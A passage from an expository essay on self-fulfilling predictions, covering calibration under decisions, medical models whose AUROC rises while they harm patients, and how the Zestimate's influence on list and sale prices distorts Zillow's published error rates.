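Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, set the harder task of predicting each person's outcome under every decision an institution could make. A school might want to know a student's chance of graduating with no help, with tutoring and with a mentor. The best decision depends on all three predictions, so the obvious way to extend calibration is to group students who share all three and check each group. If the school rounds to the nearest 10%, one prediction gives 11 possible groups, three give 1,331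 and six give almost 1.8 million. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and most groups would soon contain no students.

A weaker requirement called multiaccuracy avoids this growth. For each rule the school might use to assign help, and for each kind of help, the average prediction among the students who would get that help must match their average outcome. Kim and Perdomo prove that multiaccuracy, together with a similar check on the decisions the model itself recommends, is enough to choose good decisions for a wide range of goals. For example, the school could use the same model to maximise graduations or to make the most accurate forecasts. The second check is still difficult because a simple search for violations takes exponential time. Kim and Perdomo's learning method also needs data from a trial that assigns decisions at random.

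Kim and Perdomo also describe a case in which a common statistical method produces predictions that are useless for decisions. There are two types of people and two treatments, and each type benefits from a different treatment. Suppose the right treatment succeeds 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%, and a trial assigns them at random. A logistic regression that includes terms for the person's type and the treatment, but not for their combination, will predict a 50% chance of success for everyone. Treatment does succeed for half of the patients in the trial, so the predictions are calibrated, but a doctor can't use them to choose a treatment.

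### A calibrated pilot and a miscalibrated launch

A forecast that is calibrated in a pilot can fail elsewhere if people react differently. Suppose the agency tests its forecasts in a region where depositors follow the original equation, and settles on 50%. It then publishes the same forecast nationally, where regulators respond to warnings by supporting the bank, so that f(q) = 0.5 − 0.4q. Only 30% of those banks have runs. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation app tested on selected drivers in San Francisco before its release across the Bay Area. The company can count how many test drivers changed their route because of the app, and use that share to estimate how strongly other drivers will respond. Rodemann and colleagues use this response rate to calculate an upper limit on the error after release, but they make no assumption about the direction of the response, so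 the limit must allow for other drivers reacting in the opposite way.

### Medical models that rank patients well and harm them

Hospitals often judge a model by how well it ranks patients, usually with the AUROC. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the AUROC can rise because the model is harming people. The paper defines a model as self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. This is different from testing whether outcomes move towards the predictions.

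In their example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and in the formal version of the example it does nothing for slow-growing ones.

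Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, the first group still has 60 survivors, but the second has only 20, so 20 more patients die within six months. The model appears to have improved, with its AUROC rising from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

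Whether a rising AUROC is good news depends on who received the treatment before and who receives it now. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities for a model that splits patients into two groups:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Only patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everybody | Only patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
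| Nobody | Only patients with good prospects | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everybody | Only patients with good prospects | Harmful | Beneficial |

The first row covers many of the hospital warnings described earlier. If the treatment works, the two groups become more alike and the AUROC falls.

These results don't depend on how well the model ranked patients before the hospital adopted it, so a high AUROC on past records does not rule out harm. In simulations limited to treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues still found harmful policies that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment did not work very differently in the two groups. The table applies only if the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and nothing else changed when the model arrived. Real hospitals usually treat some patients and not others. To find out whether a model helps,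 van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives only some randomly chosen caregivers access to it.

A calibration check would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But the size of a calibration error doesn't show whether the change was good. If the hospital had instead introduced an effective treatment for those patients and 60% had survived, the error would have been just as large.

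van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about models that stay calibrated. Suppose a model's predictions match each group's outcomes in the old records and still match them after doctors start using it. Each group's outcomes must then be the same as before. For every group, either the model did not change the treatment or the change made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

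A forecast of a bank run can be calibrated even though it has a large influence on the outcome. Suppose 10% of banks had runs before an agency published any forecasts, and 50% have runs once it publishes a forecast of 50%. That forecast is calibrated once it is public, but not on the old records. A forecast of 10% matches the old records but is wrong once it is public. A company can check for such influence by comparing a model's calibration on data from before and after its release, but it has to test the same model both times. If it retrains the model in between, both tests can show good calibration even though the model has changed the outcomes.

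Such a model can still be useful. If the hospital had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The proof relies on each group having its own prediction. If two groups of equal size share a prediction of 30%, using the model could lower the risk to 20% in one and raise it to 40% in the other, and the model would still appear perfectly calibrated.

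## How much the Zestimate moves list prices and sale prices

Zillow sometimes replaces the algorithm behind the Zestimate, which quickly changes the published values of most homes even though the homes have not changed. Researchers can use these updates to separate the Zestimate's effect on prices from the effect of the home's quality, and so estimate pass-through.

Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu used three 2019 updates to the Zestimate algorithm in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* They saved the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, so they know which Zestimate was displayed before an owner set a price. Zillow's chart of a home's past Zestimates doesn't show this, because Zillow recalculates the chart when it changes the algorithm.

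After removing outliers and incomplete records, Fu, Jin and Liu had 38,491 homes that came up for sale. The Zestimate could influence each sale twice. The owner may consult it when choosing a list price. Zillow then revises the Zestimate, partly based on that list price, and buyers see both figures when deciding what to offer. The researchers estimated the two effects separately.

### Owners' list prices

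Suppose an update raises the value the algorithm gives a second bathroom from $20,000 to $30,000. The Zestimates of two-bathroom homes then rise by $10,000 relative to those of one-bathroom homes. If the list prices of two-bathroom homes also rise by $7,000 relative to the others, the Zestimate has apparently moved list prices by 70% of its own change. Fu, Jin and Liu used this method with dozens of features at once, including floor area, age, roof type and heating. Economists call such a change in the algorithm an instrument, meaning that it changes the Zestimate but should not otherwise affect the list price.

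Among 17,364 homes listed in 2019, a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the list price by 0.733%. For a $400,000 home, an extra $4,000 on the Zestimate adds about $2,900 to the list price.

The result depends on the assumption that buyers and sellers don't change how they value a home's features in the same way and at the same time as the algorithm does. This is plausible over a few weeks, because the updates are abrupt and tastes usually change slowly, but less plausible over most of a year. For example, families might pay more for a third bedroom in spring than in winter. If an April update also raised the value the algorithm gives bedrooms, the method would count the seasonal effect as an effect of the Zestimate. Fu, Jin and Liu control for general price movements in each city, but this doesn't help when only some kinds of home become more expensive.

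They therefore repeated the analysis with homes listed within about a month of an update, and the estimated effect fell from 0.733% to 0.579%. The drop is more than three times the standard error of either estimate, so changing tastes probably account for some of the original effect, which makes the lower figure the safer estimate.

*Human-Algorithm Interactions* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022), the first version of the same study, found an effect of 0.66% with a different instrument. Zillow bases each Zestimate partly on comparable homes, including some in other neighbourhoods that it rarely displays on the home's page. Owners are unlikely to know about these distant homes, so the homes should affect a list price only through the Zestimate. A rise in demand across the city could bias this estimate, since it could affect both the distant homes and the one for sale. Changing tastes, which could bias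 the other estimate, are a different problem, yet the two methods give similar answers.

### Buyers' offers

A 1% higher Zestimate after listing raises the sale price by 0.081%, according to Fu, Jin and Liu. This figure comes from comparing homes with the same list price, so it leaves out any effect the earlier Zestimate had on the sale price by changing the list price.

There is much less evidence for this step. Texas does not require buyers and sellers to disclose sale prices, so most of the Austin data was unusable. Fu, Jin and Liu also needed to know which Zestimate buyers had seen, so they kept only homes whose pages they had saved within three days of listing and before a sale was pending. That left 1,059 sales, and the 95% confidence interval ran from almost zero to 0.16%.

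The estimate also depends on how the analysis is done. Without the June update, it falls to 0.054% and is no longer distinguishable from zero. When Fu, Jin and Liu replaced the three-day limit with limits of one to five days, the estimate ranged from 0.078% to 0.181%. In the 2022 version, it was 0.26%.

There are also many instruments for only 1,059 sales, because they combine dozens of features with two updates. With so many instruments and so little data, the technique tends to give nearly the same estimate as the ordinary regression it is supposed to correct. Here the ordinary regression gives 0.078%, almost the same as the corrected figure. There may have been little bias to remove, or the correction may not have removed it.

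### From the Zestimate to the sale price

Neither 0.733% nor 0.081% is the pass-through, which covers both steps. Let k be the share of a Zestimate-driven rise in the list price that survives bargaining. If the Zestimate is still 1% too high after listing, its total effect on the sale price, in per cent, is

0.733k + 0.081.

Among the 1,059 sales, a 1% higher list price went with a 0.939% higher sale price. Using 0.939 for k gives a pass-through of 0.77, and the corresponding figures from the narrow windows give 0.66. However, this value of k is only a correlation. A new kitchen, for example, raises both the list price and what buyers will pay, whereas a mistaken Zestimate can raise the list price without improving the house. If buyers bargained away all of that unearned increase, k would be zero and the pass-through only 0.08.

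Malik and Manzoor estimated the total effect directly and found that an extra $10,000 on the Zestimate adds about $1,500 to the sale price, a pass-through of about 0.15. They also used Zillow data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, mostly from the same months, so differences between housing markets probably don't explain the gap.

Malik and Manzoor used the recalculated charts to compare the Zestimate at listing with the value a later algorithm gave the same home for the same date, and treated the difference as an error in the original. They then matched overvalued homes with undervalued ones that had similar features and similar recalculated values. The original Zestimates were on average 7.1% too high for the overvalued homes and 7.1% too low for the undervalued ones, a gap of 14.2 percentage points. The overvalued homes sold for 2.2% more, roughly 15% of that gap.

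They also measured the two steps. In the overvalued group, list prices were 1.4% higher, and sale prices were 1.2% higher among homes with similar list prices. Dividing these percentages by 14.2 makes them comparable with the other results.

| Study | Effect of a 1% higher Zestimate on the list price | Effect on the sale price, with the list price held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fu, Jin and Liu, all of 2019 | 0.73% | 0.08% |
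| Fu, Jin and Liu, narrow windows | 0.58% | 0.10% |
| Fu and colleagues, 2022 version | 0.66% | 0.26% |
| Malik and Manzoor | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Apart from the 2022 version, the studies nearly agree about buyers. They disagree about sellers by a factor of six or seven.

Malik and Manzoor's results also suggest a rough value for k. Of the 2.2% difference in sale prices, 1.2% remained when they held the list price fixed, so about 1% came through list prices, which were 1.4% higher. That makes k about 0.7. Combining this with the list-price effects that Fu, Jin and Liu found gives a pass-through of 0.5 to 0.6. For the pass-through to be as low as 0.15 with their list-price effect of 0.733%, buyers would have to bargain away about 90% of the increase in the list price.

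Several differences in design could explain the disagreement about sellers. One is that Malik and Manzoor's benchmark may contain some of the influence they wanted to measure. If Zillow's later algorithm recalculated the chart using the home's list price or later sales nearby, an inflated Zestimate could also raise the recalculated value. Matching homes on that value would hide part of the effect. Malik and Manzoor assume that the recalculation used no such information.

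The studies also look at different kinds of error. An update that adds $10,000 for a second bathroom does so for every two-bathroom home in the neighbourhood, so an owner who checks the Zestimates of similar homes will find the same increase. Malik and Manzoor compare homes with similar features, so the errors they study are more often specific to one home, and an owner can discover them by making the same check. Their result is closer to the effect of changing one estimate, while the result from the updates is closer to the effect of changing many at once. The size of the error may also matter, because an owner might trust a Zestimate that is 2% too high and ignore one that is 15% too high.

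The true pass-through is probably between 0.15 and 0.6, which is a wide range for correcting an error rate. If a Zestimate of $440,000 has a baseline error of $40,000, the measured error is $34,000 with a pass-through of 0.15 and $16,000 with a pass-through of 0.6.

### Which homes follow the estimate most

Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, found that sale prices in the Philadelphia area also responded to outside shocks to the Zestimate. The study covered 120,482 homes sold between May 2017 and May 2019. Fu, Jin and Liu caution that earlier research on the Zestimate relied largely on Zillow's recalculated charts, which may differ from the estimates buyers and sellers saw at the time.

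Yu found that people rely more on the Zestimate when their private information makes it harder to agree on a price. Similarly, in the 2022 version of Fu, Jin and Liu's study, list prices followed the Zestimate more closely in neighbourhoods with a wide mix of homes, and in the city where sale prices are not public. Malik and Manzoor, however, found a pass-through of about 0.5 for the smallest homes, worth around $50,000, and 0.1 for large ones worth around $500,000. They suggest that small homes are more standardised. If so, Yu's result would lead us to expect a lower pass-through for small homes, because buyers and sellers should find it easiest to agree on the price of a standard home.

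Whatever the reason, variation this large would distort comparisons of accuracy between types of home. If the model had the same baseline percentage error for cheap and expensive homes, but cheap homes had a pass-through of 0.5 and expensive homes 0.1, the measured error would fall by half for cheap homes and by only a tenth for expensive ones, so Zillow would appear to value cheap homes much more accurately.

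### Overvalued homes that never sell

*Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, a dissertation from Georgia State University, finds that owners of homes whose Zestimates are too high ask for too much at first, later cut the list price by 2%, and take three days longer to sell on average. They still get more than owners of similar homes whose Zestimates are too low, but they are also more likely to withdraw the home from the market without selling it.

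These withdrawals are a case of selective labels. Suppose the Zestimate is $40,000 too high for each of 100 homes. Ninety owners find a buyer who pays close to the estimate, and the other ten withdraw their homes because nobody will. The sale records then include only the 90 homes whose prices moved towards the Zestimate, so an error rate based on sales will look better than one that could include the homes that failed to sell.

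The evidence on selling times is mixed. In the 2022 version of their study, Fu, Jin and Liu found that a 1% higher Zestimate shortened the time to find a buyer by 3.9% among homes with the same list price. A high Zestimate makes a given asking price look like a bargain, but it also encourages the owner to ask for more, so this result and the dissertation's could both be right. However, Malik and Manzoor found that overvalued homes sold about four days sooner even without holding the list price fixed. That finding conflicts with the dissertation's, though it is only weakly significant.

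### Gains for buyers and sellers

The Zestimate's influence may still benefit people. In *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied about 4,000 Pittsburgh homes listed between February and October 2019. They built a model in which buyers and sellers are unsure what a home is worth and the Zestimate gives them more information. Researchers can use such a model to simulate the same market without the Zestimate.

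The simulated market works better with the Zestimate. Sellers who are less uncertain can be more patient, so they set a higher reservation price (the lowest offer they will accept) and wait for a buyer who particularly wants the home. Buyers gain because they get homes that suit them better.

Press accounts disagree about the size of these gains. INFORMS reports 5.94% for buyers and 4.36% for sellers. Miller reports 5.4% and 4.2% in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, where several of the researchers work. In both accounts, poor neighbourhoods gain the most, although the Zestimate is less accurate there. People in those neighbourhoods are more uncertain about prices, so they learn a lot from even a rough estimate. However, INFORMS reports that only 44% of homes with undervalued Zestimates brought their sellers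 a higher profit.

Miller notes that the model assumes the Zestimate is unbiased, or right on average. The model also leaves out bidding wars, and its buyers consider one home at a time. The Zestimate's influence on sale prices could be another problem. If researchers judge its accuracy by prices it has already moved, they will overestimate how much information it gives people and probably how much people gain from it.

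Pass-through can miss part of the Zestimate's influence. If the Zestimate makes sellers more patient, it can raise prices even when it is exactly right. A home that would have sold for $400,000 with no Zestimate might sell for $404,000 with a Zestimate of $400,000. The measured error would be $4,000, although the baseline error is zero. Studies that compare high Zestimates with low ones can't detect this effect, because all the homes in them have a Zestimate.

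### Whether errors last

Because Zillow uses sale prices to calculate new Zestimates, a mistake in one Zestimate might spread to other homes and persist. Fu, Jin and Liu tested this with a simulation of 10,000 similar homes, each of which would sell for 100 without a Zestimate. In week 21, they raised the Zestimates by an average of 20%. List prices and sale prices jumped, then returned to their original levels after about 60 weeks.

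The error faded because only part of it carried through each step. List prices rose by 0.733% for each 1% increase in the Zestimate, and sale prices by 0.081%. Averaging across comparable homes also cancelled out many mistakes. In a further simulation, Fu, Jin and Liu removed any Zestimate that was too far from the list price, as Zillow appears to do, and list prices recovered faster.

The simulation probably understates the Zestimate's effect on sale prices. Its sale prices respond to the latest Zestimate but not directly to the list price, so k is effectively zero. A Zestimate that is 20% too high therefore raises sale prices by only about 2%, compared with 12% if the pass-through is 0.6. A larger pass-through would make the error shrink more slowly, but even at 0.6, less than 1% of it would remain after ten rounds of retraining.

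Fu, Jin and Liu then looked for lasting effects of a real shock. They took homes that were listed before the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020, and went under contract after it. In some zip codes, these homes sold for unusually high prices relative to their list prices, and in others for unusually low ones. The researchers followed new listings in both groups until the end of 2020, controlling for the homes' features and each area's record in 2019.

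Among homes listed in May and June, sale prices were about 4.7% higher in the areas with a positive shock. The gap was 1.7% for September and October and −2.7% for November and December, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Fu, Jin and Liu conclude that the shock faded. This is reasonable for sale prices, but less clear for the Zestimates that owners saw before listing. The gap in those Zestimates was 5.6% for May and June and 4.0% for November and December. The 4.0% figure is not statistically significant, but its margin of error is about six percentage points, so the gap may not have closed.

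The test also has no comparison group of areas without Zestimates. A local shock might have faded even faster if nobody had seen an estimate.

Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, object that the pandemic was an outside disturbance, whereas they are concerned with errors that arise in the estimates themselves. They also reject the assumption that high and low errors cancel out, because both raise nearby prices in their model of a seller's market. Every home in the model sells for the estimate or its real value, whichever is higher. If the algorithm overvalues a home by $20,000, the owner gets the extra money, and the neighbours conclude that prices have risen. If it undervalues the home by $20,000, informed buyers still pay the full value, and the algorithm then raises its valuation of the location.

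This result assumes that owners never have to accept less than an inflated estimate. The Georgia State dissertation found that owners of overvalued homes often cut their prices or withdraw from the market, so the assumption is too strong in general, though it may be roughly true during a boom. The 2022 version of Fu, Jin and Liu's study gives some support to a weaker form of the argument. Buyers and sellers relied more on a Zestimate when it was close to or above the value suggested by local comparable homes than when it was below that value.

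Malik and Manzoor's theory of full reliance seems to conflict with the simulation because the two make different assumptions. Fu, Jin and Liu keep people's response to the Zestimate fixed, so their simulation can't show whether reliance will grow. Malik and Manzoor let the response grow as the published error falls, until people may stop using any other information. They also expect mistakes about individual homes to fade as long as people still use other information.

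Fu and colleagues found that people responded less to a home's Zestimate when the Zestimates of comparable homes in the same community had been far from their actual prices. They see this as a safeguard because a bad algorithm loses influence. But the same behaviour could also drive Malik and Manzoor's feedback loop, because sale prices will be close to the Zestimate wherever people follow it, which makes it look accurate.

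Even if reliance stays constant and every individual error fades, the published error rate can remain too low because Zillow measures the error when a home sells, before later sales can correct it. Suppose the algorithm overvalues a different home by $40,000 each month and the pass-through is 0.6. The first home sells for $24,000 more than it otherwise would, so Zillow records an error of $16,000. A year later, retraining may have removed almost all of that mistake's effect on the Zestimates of similar homes. But by then the algorithm has made twelve new $40,000 mistakes, and Zillow has recorded each as $16,000.

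## What published error rates for home valuations measure

Zillow publishes two error rates for the Zestimate. On July 28, 2025, Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* gave a median error of 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for homes off the market. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, gives 1.8% and 7.2% for 2025 as a whole. In August 2026, Firks put the on-market rate at 1.78%. For a $400,000 home, these rates mean a typical error of about $7,000 on the market and $28,000 off it.

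Neither the on-market nor the off-market error rate is the baseline error. The on-market rate is low largely because the Zestimate uses the owner's list price. The off-market valuation doesn't use the list price, but a Zestimate the owner saw before listing may still have influenced the sale price.

### How Zillow calculates the two rates

Zillow needs a sale price to calculate an error, so both rates come from homes that sold. It calculates the percentage error for each sale and publishes the median (Zillow, *The Zestimate explained*).

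The on-market and off-market rates differ because Zillow calculates them from different estimates. According to a December 2024 Business Insider article, quoted in the Legally Sociable blog post *It might not matter how wrong Zillow’s price estimates are* (2024), the Zestimate of a newly listed home uses the photos, details of recent renovations and the list price. It keeps changing until the home sells, and the on-market rate compares the sale price with the last Zestimate before the sale. Zillow also keeps an unpublished valuation of the same home, which it continues to update as if the owner had never listed it. The off-market rate compares the sale price with this second valuation.

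The off-market rate therefore describes homes that were on the market. Nobody can calculate it for the rest, although off-market homes make up 98% to 99% of the housing stock at any time, according to *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy* by HouseCanary, which sells valuation models. Homes that sell may differ from homes that don't. For instance, some owners renovate before selling, and owners whose Zestimate is too high are more likely to give up without selling.

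Using the last Zestimate also makes the on-market error rate look lower than it would if Zillow used the estimate that buyers first saw. The Sacramento Appraisal Blog gives the example of a home whose list price and Zestimate are both $380,000. The owner cuts the price several times, the Zestimate follows it down to $353,000, and the home sells for $350,000. Zillow records an error of $3,000, although its estimate was $30,000 above the eventual sale price when the home was listed.

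### Estimates that use the list price

Suppose Zillow's model values a home at m without the listing, the owner lists it at L, and it sells for p. If the on-market Zestimate z gives the list price a weight w, then z = (1 − w)m + wL, and

p − z = (p − L) + (1 − w)(L − m).

The first term is the gap between the sale price and the list price, which does not depend on the model. The second is the gap between the list price and the model's own valuation, and it shrinks as w grows, until at w = 1 the Zestimate equals the list price.

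Zillow does not publish w, and its neural network probably doesn't use one fixed weight, but a weight of 90% illustrates the problem. The home in the table would sell for $400,000 if nobody saw an estimate, and the model values it at $440,000 without the listing. An owner who ignores the Zestimate lists the home at $408,000 and sells it for $400,000, while one who follows it lists at $436,000 and sells for $428,000.

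| Estimate that Zillow compares with the sale price | Measured error if the owner ignores the Zestimate | Measured error if the owner follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished valuation, without the list price | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| On-market Zestimate, with 90% weight on the list price | $11,200 | $8,400 |

The model's baseline error is $40,000 throughout. Leaving out the list price reveals this error only if the owner ignored the Zestimate. If the owner followed it, the Zestimate has already moved the sale price, so the unpublished valuation looks almost as accurate as the on-market one.

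Zillow once argued against basing an estimate on the list price. In 2017, Zillow's *Home Value Estimates* compared the Zestimate with the estimates of Redfin, a rival property website, for homes in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Both companies' estimates were available for 359 homes before listing and 404 afterwards.

| | Median error before listing | Median error after listing |
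|---|---|---|
| Zestimate | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Redfin's estimate | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| List price | – | 3.6% |

Redfin's estimates were less accurate than Zillow's before the homes were listed for sale and more accurate afterwards. Zillow said this was because Redfin calculated its later estimates directly from the list price. When someone in South Carolina accidentally listed a $129,900 home for $129,900,000, Redfin's estimate rose above $130 million, while the Zestimate stayed at about $120,000. The home sold for $130,000. Zillow compared Redfin's method to asking someone what they plan to charge for a car and then presenting the answer as an estimate of the car's value.

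At the time, Zillow used the list price only to choose between valuations it had calculated without that price. If its submodels valued a home at $40,000, $50,000 and $100,000, it might publish $50,000 at first and switch to $100,000 when the owner listed the home for $95,000. This was already a form of leakage, since the list price decided which valuation Zillow would later compare with the sale price. In June 2019, Zillow made the list price a direct input, together with the listing's description and the number of days on the market. In the same update, it trained the model to estimate a home's quality from photos. Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm* reported a new median error below 2% for listed homes.

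Most of the improvement since then seems to come from the listings. In an analysis of almost two million sales from 2016, Zillow's *Putting Accuracy in Context* found a median error of 7.7% for the Zestimate when a home was first listed and 3.6% for the last Zestimate before the sale. By July 2025, the on-market rate had fallen by about half, to 1.83%, but the rate without the list price was 7.01%. The 7.7% and 7.01% are only roughly comparable, because the first refers to the Zestimate on the day of listing and the second to the unpublished valuation.

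To judge the on-market rate, we need to compare it with the error of the list price. In 2016, the last list price before the sale had a median error of 2.7%, so a website that repeated list prices would have been more accurate than the Zestimate. Zillow's on-market rate is now 1.83%, which is better than 2.7%, but without a current error rate for list prices, we can't tell how much the model improves on them.

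List prices also influence sale prices, and Zillow recognised that this hides some errors in list prices. A home listed too cheaply may sell at its list price, which then looks accurate even though the home could have sold for more. Zillow therefore repeated its 2016 comparison using only homes that sold for less than their first list price. The median error of those list prices was 5.8%, compared with 4.2% for all sales, while the Zestimate's error hardly changed. This adjustment goes too far, because it also excludes homes that owners priced correctly and sold at the list price. The same reasoning applies to the Zestimate. An owner who trusts a low Zestimate may list and sell at that price, and Zillow will then count the estimate as accurate.

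The list price can't account for the whole gap between the two error rates, because a new listing also corrects facts such as the number of bathrooms. Some appraisers do blame it for the whole gap, as one post in *3.6 Crunch Time*, a discussion on an appraisers' forum, does. The list price can also reflect things that owners know about their homes and no public record contains, so a model that uses it can predict the sale price better. Including it helps a buyer who wants to know what a home will probably sell for, but a buyer who suspects that the owner is asking too much needs an estimate that leaves it out.

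### Correcting the off-market rate

The off-market rate is the better starting point for estimating the baseline error, because the valuation behind it ignores the list price. The rate still needs correcting if the Zestimate influences list prices. Researchers who studied Zillow's 2019 algorithm updates found that owners raised their list prices by 0.58% to 0.73% for every 1% increase in the Zestimate, although Zillow maintains that the Zestimate "does not set or influence a home's list price". Those owners saw the ordinary Zestimate before listing, and it probably shares most of its mistakes with the unpublished valuation.

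If influence multiplies every error by 1 − α, dividing the published rate by 1 − α gives the baseline error. With Malik and Manzoor's estimated pass-through of 0.15, the baseline error is 7.01% ÷ 0.85, or about 8.2%.

The research on algorithm updates gives a much higher pass-through. Its list-price effect is 0.733, and each 1% increase in list price went with a 0.939% increase in sale price. Multiplying the two gives an α of 0.69. This excludes any effect of the Zestimate that buyers see after the listing, because that Zestimate includes the list price and so isn't the valuation behind the off-market error rate. Dividing the off-market rate of 7.01% by 1 − α, or 0.31, gives a baseline error of 22.6%.

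Both results are too high because they treat noise in sale prices as the model's error. Norman Miller's *Lessons From a Lifetime of Running Hsg Models* identifies out-of-town buyers as one source of this noise. They paid 4.5% more than other buyers in research from 2015 and 8% more in research from 1977. No valuation of a home can predict who will buy it. Dividing the published rate by 1 − α enlarges this noise, even though the model's influence may not have reduced it.

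We can remove the noise first if we know how large it is. Suppose the valuation errors and the noise both follow a bell curve. The median error is then about 0.67 standard deviations, so a median of 7.01% corresponds to a standard deviation of 10.4%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5%, the part that comes from the valuation is √(10.4² − 5²), or 9.1%, and its median is 6.1%. Dividing 6.1% by 0.85 gives 7.2% instead of 8.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

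| Pass-through α | Baseline error with no noise | With noise of 5% | With noise of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| 0.15 | 8.2% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 12.3% | 8.9% |
| 0.69 | 22.6% | 19.8% | 14.4% |

At a pass-through of 0.15, the baseline error is lower than the published 7.01% if the noise is above about 5.5%. If the Zestimate's influence also shrinks the noise, as in Malik and Manzoor's model, dividing the published error by 1 − α correctly removes that influence. The result still includes the noise that sale prices would have had without the Zestimate.

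The 22.6% figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that half of these valuations are off by more than $90,000 on a $400,000 home. Error rates from King County allow a rough check. If the pass-through were 0.69, Zillow's 7.8% error before listing would correspond to a baseline error of about 25%, and sale prices would typically have moved 17% from their baseline values. Even a rival that knew every baseline value would then have missed by 17%, but Redfin missed by only 9.1%. Redfin could have done that well only if its estimates shared at least a third of each Zillow mistake. This is possible, since both companies use public records, so the check makes 0.69 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

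The most doubtful assumption is that owners follow large mistakes as closely as small ones. Few owners of a $400,000 home would list it at $490,000 because of a website's estimate. If people ignore the largest mistakes, those mistakes appear in the off-market rate at nearly full size. A model with a typical baseline error of 22.6% would then have a published rate far above 7.01%.

The 0.939 is also only a correlation, and buyers may bargain away more of an increase that comes from a mistaken Zestimate. If 70% of the increase remains after bargaining, as Malik and Manzoor's results suggest, α falls to about 0.5. For α between 0.15 and 0.5, the table gives baseline errors from 5.3% to 14%, and the assumed noise affects them almost as much as the influence does. Zillow could narrow this range by hiding the Zestimates of randomly chosen homes.

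### Appraisals that follow the agreed price

American mortgage lenders often require an appraisal before they lend, and a licensed appraiser usually inspects the home. When someone is buying the home, the appraiser normally knows the contract price, the price the buyer and seller have already agreed on, so the appraisal may not be an independent check on either the Zestimate or the sale price.

Knowing a price can change a professional's judgement of value. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, tour a house and value it. The agents received the same information about the house and its neighbourhood, except for the list price, which the researchers varied. Agents who saw a list price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and agents who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. An extra $18,000 on the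 list price added about $7,400 to the valuation, or 41% of the difference. Few of the agents named the list price as an important influence. The experiment was small, and its participants were estate agents whose answers didn't affect any loan. But because the researchers chose the list prices, the house itself can't explain the difference in valuations.

Real appraisals show a similar pattern. *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) reports that extensive research has confirmed that appraisers value a home at or above the contract price "the vast majority of the time". If appraisers didn't know that price and were as likely to be too low as too high, about half their valuations would be below it.

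This could also have causes other than anchoring. The price a buyer has agreed to pay is evidence of what the home is worth, so an appraiser should give it some weight. A low appraisal can also end a sale or lead the seller to accept less, so records of completed sales will contain too few low appraisals. Whatever the reason, an appraisal that matches the contract price adds little information. Suppose half of all homes are overpriced, and appraisals reach the contract price for 98% of the fairly priced homes and 90% of the overpriced ones. An appraisal that reaches the contract price then lowers the chance that the home is overpriced only from 50% to 48%.

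Checking an inflated Zestimate against an appraisal can therefore repeat the check against the sale price. For example, the $440,000 Zestimate raises the sale price from $400,000 to $428,000. An appraiser who valued the home at $400,000 without knowing the contract price would reveal the whole $40,000 error. If the appraiser instead confirms the $428,000 contract price, the Zestimate looks only $12,000 too high, as it does when compared with the sale price.

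Appraisals for refinancing avoid part of this problem because there is no sale and so no contract price. *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods*, from Clear Capital, another valuation company, recommends them as a benchmark for AVMs on the grounds that the models usually don't have access to a list price or the appraiser's figure. It also warns that such an appraisal is an opinion, not a price anyone paid. The appraiser may also have looked up the Zestimate. The lack of a sale price makes refinance appraisals hard to check for bias. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, who studied nine million of them, note that most earlier researchers had to compare appraisals with noisy AVM valuations or with updated prices from earlier sales. If lenders then use appraisals to test AVMs, each method is being judged against the other.

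### Testing models before a home is listed

Lenders have more reason than house-hunters to care about the off-market error, because they use AVMs for home equity loans and refinancing, where the home is usually not for sale. A model that is accurate only when it has a list price to work from is of little use for these loans. *Governing Automated Valuation Models* (Brookings, 2023) reports that federal agencies and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have allowed more lending to rely on AVMs.

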